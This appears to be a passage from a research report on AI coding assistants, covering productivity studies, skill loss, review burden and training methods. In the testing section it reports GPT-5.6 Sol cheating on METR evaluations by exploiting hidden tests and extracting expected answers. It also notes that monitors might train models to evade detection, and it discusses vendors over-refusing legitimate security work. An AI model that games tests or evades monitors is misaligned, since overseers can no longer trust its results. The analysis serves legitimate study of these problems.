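Most developers want to work faster, and researchers can measure whether they succeed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial that de Moor and colleagues cited, in which developers misjudged their own speed. The researchers recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on them for an average of five years. The contributors listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the contributors mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools at the time.

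| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI cut her time by a fifth would believe the same task would have taken her 149 minutes without it. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were reasonable judges of time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

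A reward based on their reactions would contain the same mistake, because developers can't complain about a slowdown they haven't noticed. But the trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that developers would choose the slower of two assistants. If they overrate both equally, their choice could still be right. The risk is an update that makes work more pleasant without making it faster. Some developers said AI made their work easier, and it can be reasonable to give up some speed for that. But they thought they had gained speed, so they weren't knowingly making that trade.

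Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The result is also probably out of date. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%), and the new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%).

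Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The missing tasks are likely those where AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger than these figures.

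The follow-up doesn't show whether developers have become better at judging that gain. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building before, such as an elaborate dashboard. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

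### Learning less

A developer can at least time herself. It is harder for her to notice what she hasn't learned.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in an experiment for Anthropic with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could also ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

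The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is 15% of 27. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, perhaps because the median programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one error for the median programmer with AI.

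Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
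| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more capable. The overall difference between the two halves is better evidence because the assistant was assigned at random, but it comes from one quiz, taken within about an hour, on a library that nobody needed for their job. Shen and Tamkin didn't test coding agents, but they expect, plausibly, that agents would reduce learning further because they require less of the developer.

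Behavioural feedback would have misranked these sessions. The four people who had the assistant write everything used its code, met few errors and finished first, so a vendor would probably have recorded their sessions as the most successful. After the quiz, some of the people given the assistant said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. A vendor that records reactions within an hour of an edit would normally miss these comments.

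Weaker skills also make later feedback less accurate, because a developer who can't debug Trio code will approve more faulty Trio code.

### The paternalism objection

An assistant that refused to write Trio code until she had tried it herself could protect her interests, but most developers would find it insufferable, with some reason. She knows when the release is due, whether she will ever use Trio again and what she wants from her career, and the assistant usually doesn't. A quiz taken by 52 people is weak evidence for overruling her. A vendor allowed to override her choices for her own good could also do so for its own profit, and she would have trouble telling the difference.

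It is also hard to know when a developer would want to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the same person can be a learner in one area and an expert in others, as when a professional picks up an unfamiliar library. An assistant that does the effortful work by default therefore removes some of her chances to learn in unfamiliar areas, but just saves her time in areas she has already mastered.

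The best reply to the objection is that an assistant can inform the developer without overruling her. It can write the code she asked for, add two sentences about the idea behind it and offer to explain more. Shen and Tamkin note that ChatGPT and Claude Code have learning modes, which developers can choose to use. An assistant could also show her how long comparable tasks took her with and without its help, and leave the decision to her.

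The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, takes a similar position. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the model should respond differently if she has said she wants to improve.

Reading an assistant's notes takes a developer's attention, and training on her reactions could teach the assistant to leave out useful ones. Suppose each note takes 10 seconds to read, and one in 50 saves her an hour the following month. The average note then saves her 72 seconds, about seven times as long as it takes to read. But she will find 49 of the 50 notes mildly annoying, and the other will help her only long after the vendor has recorded her reaction. A vendor that wants to keep such notes needs other evidence of their value, such as what developers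 say about them a month later.

The paternalism objection is strongest when the developer is the one harmed by her choice, but with software, much of the harm is to other people.

### The people who deal with the code

Colleagues are usually the first people affected. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

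AI accounts for only part of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for company-wide changes, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the company turned to automated review.

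| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to roughly 65, so they were not simply reviewing less.

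The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise as a result, and after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss production incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

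The author had a productive month, but the reviewer had twice as much to read. The usual feedback signals record only the author's reactions, so training on them doesn't account for the reviewer's extra work. Rewarding merges as well wouldn't necessarily help, because an approval without comment would count as much as a careful review.

Employers are in a stronger position, since they pay for the assistant and can switch to another. But the developer whose reactions train it may not see the bill. At this company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even $856 is small compared with a developer's salary, and the employer may well consider it worth paying. But training an assistant only on developers' approval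 would not reward it for keeping costs down.

### More code, but not more use

The people who use the finished software are even further removed from the feedback. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to study how much of the extra code reaches users. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week a year earlier. The table shows activity after adopting all three generations of tools (code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work on their own), relative to no adoption.

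| Measure | Activity after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage needs, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, that elasticity gives

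$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ is the code coming in, $H$ is the human effort and $Y$ is what comes out. The exponent is $(0.25-1)/0.25 = -3$. If both inputs start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also did more.

They also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has broadly risen since mid-2025, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new applications never found even a modest audience. The new applications may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

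These findings don't mean that the assistants are harmful. A 30% increase in releases is a substantial gain, and the study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, is more optimistic about work at Anthropic, calculating that coding agents more than doubled its researchers' output. The calculation is based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with its conclusion.

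Still, acceptance and edit persistence measure outcomes near the top of the table, where the gains are largest. To train for value to the software's users, a laboratory would need evidence about the outcomes at the bottom, but that evidence arrives late and is hard to trace to any particular suggestion.

### How vendors rank people's wishes

People who never use the assistant can't supply feedback, so their protection depends largely on rules that others write. The most detailed public examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both distinguish the user, who is the person typing, from the business that builds a product on the model, which OpenAI calls the "developer" and Anthropic calls the "operator". This report calls that business the business customer, and someone who writes software in its code editor is a user.

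The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks authority in the order root, system, developer and user, according to UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*. OpenAI says that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI's hard rules are mostly prohibitions, and neither users nor business customers can override them. Within those limits, the *Model Spec* (2025) aims to give people as much freedom as is safe and feasible. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has a similar order but relies more on the model's judgment.

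| Whose wishes | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Its hard rules come first | It gets the most trust, but Claude may refuse it something seriously unethical |
| The business customer | Prevails over the user | Can limit Claude's help to users, but can't turn Claude against them |
| The user | Prevails over default behaviour | Gets somewhat less trust than the business customer by default |
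| Everyone else | Has no place in the order, but rules against harm apply | Can't direct Claude, but Claude should consider their interests |

Suppose a business customer asks for a cancellation page that is deliberately hard to find. The developer doesn't mind, so everyone with authority agrees, and only the shoppers are worse off. OpenAI's earlier stated aim was to prevent serious harm to "our users or others". That clearly covers fraud victims, but less clearly a shopper who pays for an extra month because she couldn't find the cancellation page. Under the constitution, the model should weigh her interests even if no specific rule covers the page. This probably protects third parties better in minor cases, but it also makes the assistant harder to predict, and businesses have a legitimate interest in knowing what a tool will do.

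Both documents describe intended behaviour, and a model can fall short of it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did when it did not stay within the limits of its authorisation. The vendors also wrote the documents, so they still decide how much third parties count.

### Security work

The conflict between developers and third parties is sharpest in computer security. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, including some that developers make for legitimate reasons. An engineer who suspects a flaw in her company's payment system might ask for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to convince her manager that the flaw is real. Writing it would match her instructions, intentions and informed preferences, but a thief could send the same request.

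Approval can't show whether the assistant should help in this case, because thieves like working exploits as much as engineers do, and both dislike refusals. The owners of the stolen cards give no feedback on the session. Training on approval alone would therefore push the assistant towards helping everyone who asked.

Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an exploit. One is a thief, and the other 999 are honest and would each save $200 worth of work, so helping them is worth about $200,000. If the thief would cause more damage than that, it is better to refuse everybody. But if there is a 90% chance that the thief would succeed without the assistant, the damage would have to exceed about $2 million to justify refusing. The figure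 would be higher if the exploits led companies to fix flaws sooner.

The right policy therefore depends on how many requests are malicious, how much damage they would do and how much the assistant's help would add, none of which can be inferred from a developer's reaction. The vendor can estimate these better than any one developer, but it also wants to avoid blame for an attack, which could lead it to make the assistant refuse too often.

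The vendor also has options between helping everybody and helping nobody. The assistant could explain the flaw and write the repair without writing the exploit, and that may be all many developers need. For the others, the vendor could check who is asking and give vetted security teams more access. That would suit a bank better than a student or an independent researcher, who may struggle to prove good intentions.

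The paternalism objection is weak here, because the refusal doesn't depend on a judgment about what is good for the engineer. She is still right to complain if the vendor refuses far more than the risk justifies.

### Preferences or the standards of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for AI alignment. One of their objections is that preferences leave out the reasons behind them, such as whether a developer chose the shorter of two functions because it was elegant or because she was in a hurry. Some values may also have no common scale. A developer might have no fixed view on how much of her customers' privacy a faster page is worth, but a single reward score always implies a specific trade-off between the two.

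They also object that theories of rational choice describe how to pursue preferences consistently but don't determine which preferences are acceptable, since the thief's preferences may be perfectly consistent. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

A coding assistant's role might resemble that of a conscientious contractor, who normally follows the client's preferences about code comments without argument. She would also tell the client that the free-shipping threshold had changed, and she wouldn't write a special case to fool the client's manager, even if the client wanted one.

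The argument for using developers' preferences as the target is that it assumes the least, since anyone who chooses a different target has to claim to know better than the developer what she should want. Her preferences are her own, and she can correct an assistant that gets them wrong. Someone has to write standards for a role, and so far it has mostly been vendors. A negotiation among everyone affected by coding assistants would be enormous, and the largest companies would probably dominate it.

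This is a good argument against letting a vendor decide how much a developer should learn or how she should lay out her code. It is weaker as a defence of RLHF, because the vendor already decides which reactions to count, how to weight heavy users and how long an edit must last. Those decisions are presumptuous too, and they are harder to criticise than a published standard because outsiders usually can't see them.

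The argument also doesn't give a developer authority over other people's money or data. Deferring to her about the thief's exploit or the hidden cancellation page would assume that the people harmed don't matter. Her preferences should therefore take priority when a choice mainly affects her and she has the relevant information, but the standards of a role should when it affects others.

Many choices affect both the developer and other people. Whether a developer learns Trio matters mostly to her while she is working on a personal project, but it also matters to other people when she is the only person reviewing the Trio code that handles their payments.

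## Other routes to the same goal

A laboratory can train an assistant without relying on developers' reactions, for example by rewarding it for passing tests or by having another model judge its work against written rules. Some of these methods could also protect people who never use the assistant, such as shoppers whose cards the code charges. Nobody appears to have trained the same model with each method and asked developers to judge the results, so any claim that RLHF is the most promising has to rest on what each method can measure, what it costs and how it fails.

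### Rewards from tests

The main rival is the verifiable reward. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, used one to train Meta's Llama models on competitive programming problems. RLEF stands for reinforcement learning with execution feedback, and one training step works like this:

1. The model reads a problem and writes a program.
2. A computer runs the program on a few public tests. If any of them fails, the model sees the error and tries again, up to three attempts in all.
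3. Once a program passes the public tests, or the model runs out of attempts, the computer runs a further set of private tests that the model never sees.
4. The model gets a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. An earlier attempt that contains no valid code costs 0.2.
5. Training updates the model's weights to raise the reward, under a KL penalty like the one in RLHF.

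Suppose the problem is to write the median function and one public test uses the list 1, 2, 3, 4. If the model starts with function B, the faulty one-line version, the test result shows that the answer should be 2.5, not 3. The model can then write function A, pass the private tests and receive a reward of 1. If the public tests had only lists of odd length, function B would pass them all, become the final answer and receive a reward of −1 from the private tests. The private tests also stop the model from copying expected answers into its code, for example by returning 2.5 whenever the list is 1, 2, 3, 4.

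Training raised the larger model's success rate with three attempts per problem from 27.5% to 40.1%, and the smaller model's from 10.5% to 16.0%. Most of the larger model's gain came from learning to use the test results. Before training, it solved 26% of problems in three independent attempts and 27% when given its errors. After training, it solved 30% and 40%. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the real test results with results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired their programs much less often.

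The gain was smaller when the models had more tries. With 100 attempts and ten final answers per problem, the larger model improved only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Training may have made its attempts less varied, so part of the benefit was needing fewer attempts to find solutions it could already find. That is still useful to developers, who don't want to read many programs for each problem.

Those models are from 2024, and companies have since used the method on a much larger scale. Cursor reports that Composer got better at coding during reinforcement learning until it solved most of its training problems, so the company had to keep selecting and creating harder ones. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and Composer has to rebuild it. The project's tests for that feature supply the reward,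 so nobody has to judge the code. Cursor doesn't quantify how much this training helped.

### How tests go wrong

In the failing shipping test example, the special case for $60 orders would earn full marks. Existing tests are also often wrong, which adds to the problem of missing tests.

#### Tests that reject good code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were the problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them:

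| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require particular details of the implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One problem, for example, requires a tool that reads Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

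The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models often failed. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Even if all the others were sound, a model would struggle to score much above 84% unless it already knew the answers. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce from memory an original fix or exact details of a problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

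Such flaws make a benchmark's scores misleading. Laboratories also build training tasks from existing projects and their tests, and the same flaws there would train agents to behave in the wrong ways. Tests that check for unmentioned features, for example, would reward an agent for doing more than the developer asked, which is already a common failure in Tang and colleagues' sessions.

#### Tests that accept bad code

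OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass.

The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points must have come from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which led the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to drop the test.

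#### Cheating

A capable model can also look for ways to pass without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half of the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
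|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

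This evaluation shows how badly an automatic score can mislead. A laboratory that used these tasks for training and failed to detect the cheating would have rewarded it. Because this was an evaluation and not training, the result doesn't show where the model learned to cheat.

Composer 2.5 found similar shortcuts during training. In one task, it found a leftover Python type-checker cache and worked out the file's format to recover a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (a program's compiled form) to reconstruct an outside library's interface. A developer who had accidentally lost a function might be delighted by this, but in training it earned the model credit for rebuilding code without learning to write it.

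Cursor used monitoring agents to find and diagnose these shortcuts. Monitoring helps, but METR sees a risk in relying on it. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. It may worry more if future models show much less misbehaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A laboratory that penalises every shortcut its monitors catch might therefore train a model to take only the shortcuts they miss.

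#### Tests or approval?

Tests have two large advantages over human approval. They cost little to run, and a laboratory can correct them permanently. Once someone adds a list of even length to the median tests, function B fails every time, but a developer who learns to check for this may forget a week later.

Adding more automatic checks works less well for matters of taste. Cursor gives the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions to improve its score on a measure of complexity, which makes the code harder to follow. A person reading the code would probably notice, so human judgment remains useful even for qualities that a program can roughly measure.

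### Learning directly from comparisons

Direct preference learning methods, such as DPO, train on the comparisons without a reward model. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) asked when these methods are worth using. They distinguish preferences with a verifiable best answer, such as correctness, from those without one, such as efficiency, where a faster program may always exist.

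For preferences with a verifiable best answer, they expected fine-tuning on good examples to be enough. They reasoned from a weakness of DPO, which only requires the preferred output to become more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model writes the correct function A 30% of the time, function B 20% and a third function, which forgets to sort the list, 50%. The only comparison in the data prefers A to B. DPO could satisfy that comparison perfectly with a model that never writes B but writes A only 20% of the time and the faulty third function, which nobody judged, 80% of the time. Fine-tuning on A would instead push its share towards 100%.

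The same movement could help when the best answer is unknown. If the third function is faster than both functions being compared, DPO might lead the model to it, while fine-tuning would keep training it to copy A. Yin and colleagues therefore expected fine-tuning followed by DPO to work best for efficiency, simplicity and brevity.

They tested this on six small models. The table shows the results for one of the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Except for security, each figure is the share of 500 problems for which at least one of five programs passed all the tests and met the criterion. The efficiency and simplicity criteria require a program to beat the benchmark's own solution.

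| Criterion | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Free of warnings about bad style or structure | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| Secure (separate benchmark) | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| More efficient | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Simpler | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% |

The evidence supports their expectation about verifiable preferences. Fine-tuning on good examples matched or beat DPO, which learns from comparisons, on correctness for all six models, and it did much better on security. This counts against premise 2 of the argument for RLHF, that examples are a poor way to teach a model what developers want, at least for correctness and security.

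The evidence for adding DPO is much weaker. It raised the efficiency scores of four of the six models, but by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500, and lowered another's by 2.6 points. Five of the six scored better on simplicity with fine-tuning alone. DPO looks better if only programs that passed the tests are counted, since a larger share of those were efficient in five of the six models, but developers also care how often the program works.

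Yin and colleagues built their preference pairs using tests, a tool that detects bad style, a count of processor instructions and the length of the code. To teach brevity, they treated the shortest correct program as preferred and the longest as rejected. Despite its title, the study used no human judgments. Mokhova and colleagues found that experts disagree about such matters, so the study can't show which method is best for real differences of taste.

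In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) tested DPO and BoNBoN, a related method that trains a model to imitate the best of several of its own answers and avoid the worst. They used five models with up to 8 billion parameters. For training that started from versions that already followed instructions, they report average relative gains of 4.9% on functional tasks, such as passing tests, and 10.6% on qualities such as readability and style.

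Those averages probably include only the cases that improved. Another AI model scored quality out of 10, and its scores after DPO were:

| Model | Quality before | Quality after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.42 | 6.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.59 | 7.58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 6.19 | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Only Llama 3 clearly improved, but its correctness on HumanEval fell from 61% to 56%. The average relative change across the five models was a loss of about 1%. Sivapiran and Uddin also report two different figures for improved functional cases, 51% in their summary and 15.8% in their detailed results, perhaps because the lower figure excludes tiny changes.

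Direct preference learning is therefore simple to run, but its benefits for code are small and inconsistent in these studies. Like RLHF, it inherits every error in the comparisons, and it also makes the model more likely to memorise those comparisons. Larger models might respond better. Neither study compared it with RLHF that used a learned reward model, so they don't show which is better.

### Feedback in words

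A comparison contains very little information, whether a laboratory uses DPO or a reward model. If a developer rejects function B, her choice doesn't show whether she disliked its brevity or its answer. A short comment, such as "this is wrong when the list has an even number of entries", gives the reason.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model using written feedback on its code. They took basic Python problems that the model had failed and paid people to explain what was wrong. In one problem, the model was supposed to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list but added the three lowest numbers of any kind. The annotator pointed out that the code should ignore negative numbers and zero. A second copy of the model, trained to make repairs, used the comment to rewrite the program. If the new version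 passed the tests, they trained the original model to imitate it.

| What the model learned from | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| No further training | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% |
| People's repairs | 33% |
| Model's repairs, using people's comments | 36% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, using its own comments | 19–25% |

The gain from 26% to 36% required only 78 repaired programs, plus 44 more comments to train the copy that made the repairs. The training examples may have worked so well because they resembled the model's own code. With only 100 test problems, though, the difference between 33% and 36% could easily be due to chance.

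The annotators received an average of $23 and took 27 minutes for each sample, including writing a repair and a comment. Comments alone would cost less, but probably still more than most comparisons. Model-written comments were a poor substitute in 2023. InstructGPT sometimes praised faulty code, and its comments covered an average of 1.1 bugs, compared with 1.8 for comments written by people. Chen and colleagues expected this gap to narrow as models improved, and it probably has.

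Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with hints that correct a single step, so the model doesn't need a whole repaired program to imitate. Suppose Composer has a 30% chance of calling a tool that doesn't exist, but a 2% chance when a hint lists the available tools. Training moves the 30% towards 2% at that step, and the ordinary reward trains the rest of the session.

| | Chen and colleagues | Composer 2.5 |
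|---|---|---|
| Who writes the words | Paid annotators | Cursor, in a way it doesn't explain |
| What the model learns to copy | A complete repaired program | Its own behaviour when it has the hint |
| What checks the result | Unit tests | No separate check of each hint |
| Reported benefit | 10 percentage points | No figure |

Cursor could use hints for things that tests can't measure, including coding style and communication, because no test has to confirm the improvement. But a bad hint teaches bad behaviour just as efficiently. The method also depends on the model's ability to use the hint. If a reminder to keep functions short doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model has nothing to learn from it.

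Developers already write a lot of this kind of feedback for free. When a developer tells an agent to leave the database alone, a vendor could record only that she was dissatisfied, or it could turn her message into a hint at the step where the agent touched the database. The hint would preserve the reason for her complaint, but someone would still have to decide whether the rule applied to all projects or only to hers.

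### Written principles

A laboratory can also write down the principles it wants followed and have a model apply them. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, called constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, the model criticises its own drafts against a written principle, rewrites them and learns to imitate the new versions. In the second, a model compares pairs of outputs against the principles, and its choices, instead of people's, are used to train a reward model.

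For a coding assistant, one principle might be "do not write code whose only purpose is to pass a particular test". In the shipping example, the judge would receive the developer's request, this principle and two possible changes. One adds the special case for $60 orders, and the other updates the test and tells the developer about the new threshold. The judge then assigns a probability to each answer. If it is 90% confident that the second change follows the principle better, training uses 0.9 as the target in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the second change should score higher by

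$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

If the judge were only 60% confident, the gap would be 0.4. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it does with human comparisons.

This method handles many cases at little cost, and fatigue doesn't affect the judge's reviews of long changes. A principle can also protect people whose reactions the vendor never sees. "Do not make it harder for customers to cancel" covers the hidden cancellation page, even if every developer who asks for one is pleased with it. If the laboratory publishes its principles, outsiders can object to them, which they can't easily do with a reward model.

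The main difficulty is getting the judge to apply its principles correctly. In Mokhova and colleagues' tests, models often failed to match a style's description to the code, so a judge given a principle favouring light comments could reward heavy ones. Liu and colleagues' critics also tended to accept code with reassuring comments. Such errors could be worse than individual labellers' errors, because a single judge makes the same mistakes every time and these don't cancel out.

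Principles also conflict. "Finish the task" and "ask when the request is unclear" call for opposite actions on the shipping test, and the judge has to weigh them. The laboratory can add a rule for that case, but not for every case. So this method probably works best for requirements that are easy to state and apply to nearly everyone, such as reporting failures honestly. It is less suited to deciding whether an abstraction is worth its complexity.

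### Assistance games

The methods described so far score what the assistant does, whereas an assistance game changes the problem it is solving. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) propose such games as an alternative to RLHF in *AssistanceZero*. They argue that RLHF rewards single responses that people rate highly, which discourages an assistant from asking questions or admitting that it doesn't know what the user wants.

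In an assistance game, the person and the assistant are two players with the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\big], \qquad R_t = R(s_t, h_t, a_t; \theta).$$

At step $t$, the project is in state $s_t$, the person does $h_t$, the assistant does $a_t$, and both get the reward $R_t$. The last step is $T$. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The assistant can't see the person's goal, $\theta$, so it has to infer it from what she does.

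#### Why the assistant would ask

Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a developer wants it to update the shipping test and 30% sure that she wants the old threshold back. The right change is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If her answer to a question would settle the matter, and the time and annoyance of being asked reduce the value by 0.2, asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the assistant should ask.

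More generally, if it is sure of its best guess with probability $p$ and a question costs $c$, it should ask when

$$1 - c > 2p - 1, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < 1 - \frac{c}{2}.$$

If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.2, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure what the developer wants. If it received the same penalty but no credit for what followed, it would ask only below 40%. The thresholds differ because the assistance game also counts the better change that the answer makes possible. The game also avoids the opposite problem of asking too often, which Cursor had when Composer learned to ask questions to escape the penalty for bad edits. If the developer has already explained exactly what she wants, $p$ is close to 1 and another question only wastes her time.

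RLHF could give an assistant much the same reason to ask questions if its reward covered the whole session, so Laidlaw and colleagues' objection applies mainly to training on single responses. Their more fundamental argument is that the reward in the game depends on the person's real goal, not her approval, so an assistant gains nothing by fooling her. Hiding an error message, for example, might please a developer but wouldn't make the installation work.

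#### The Minecraft experiment

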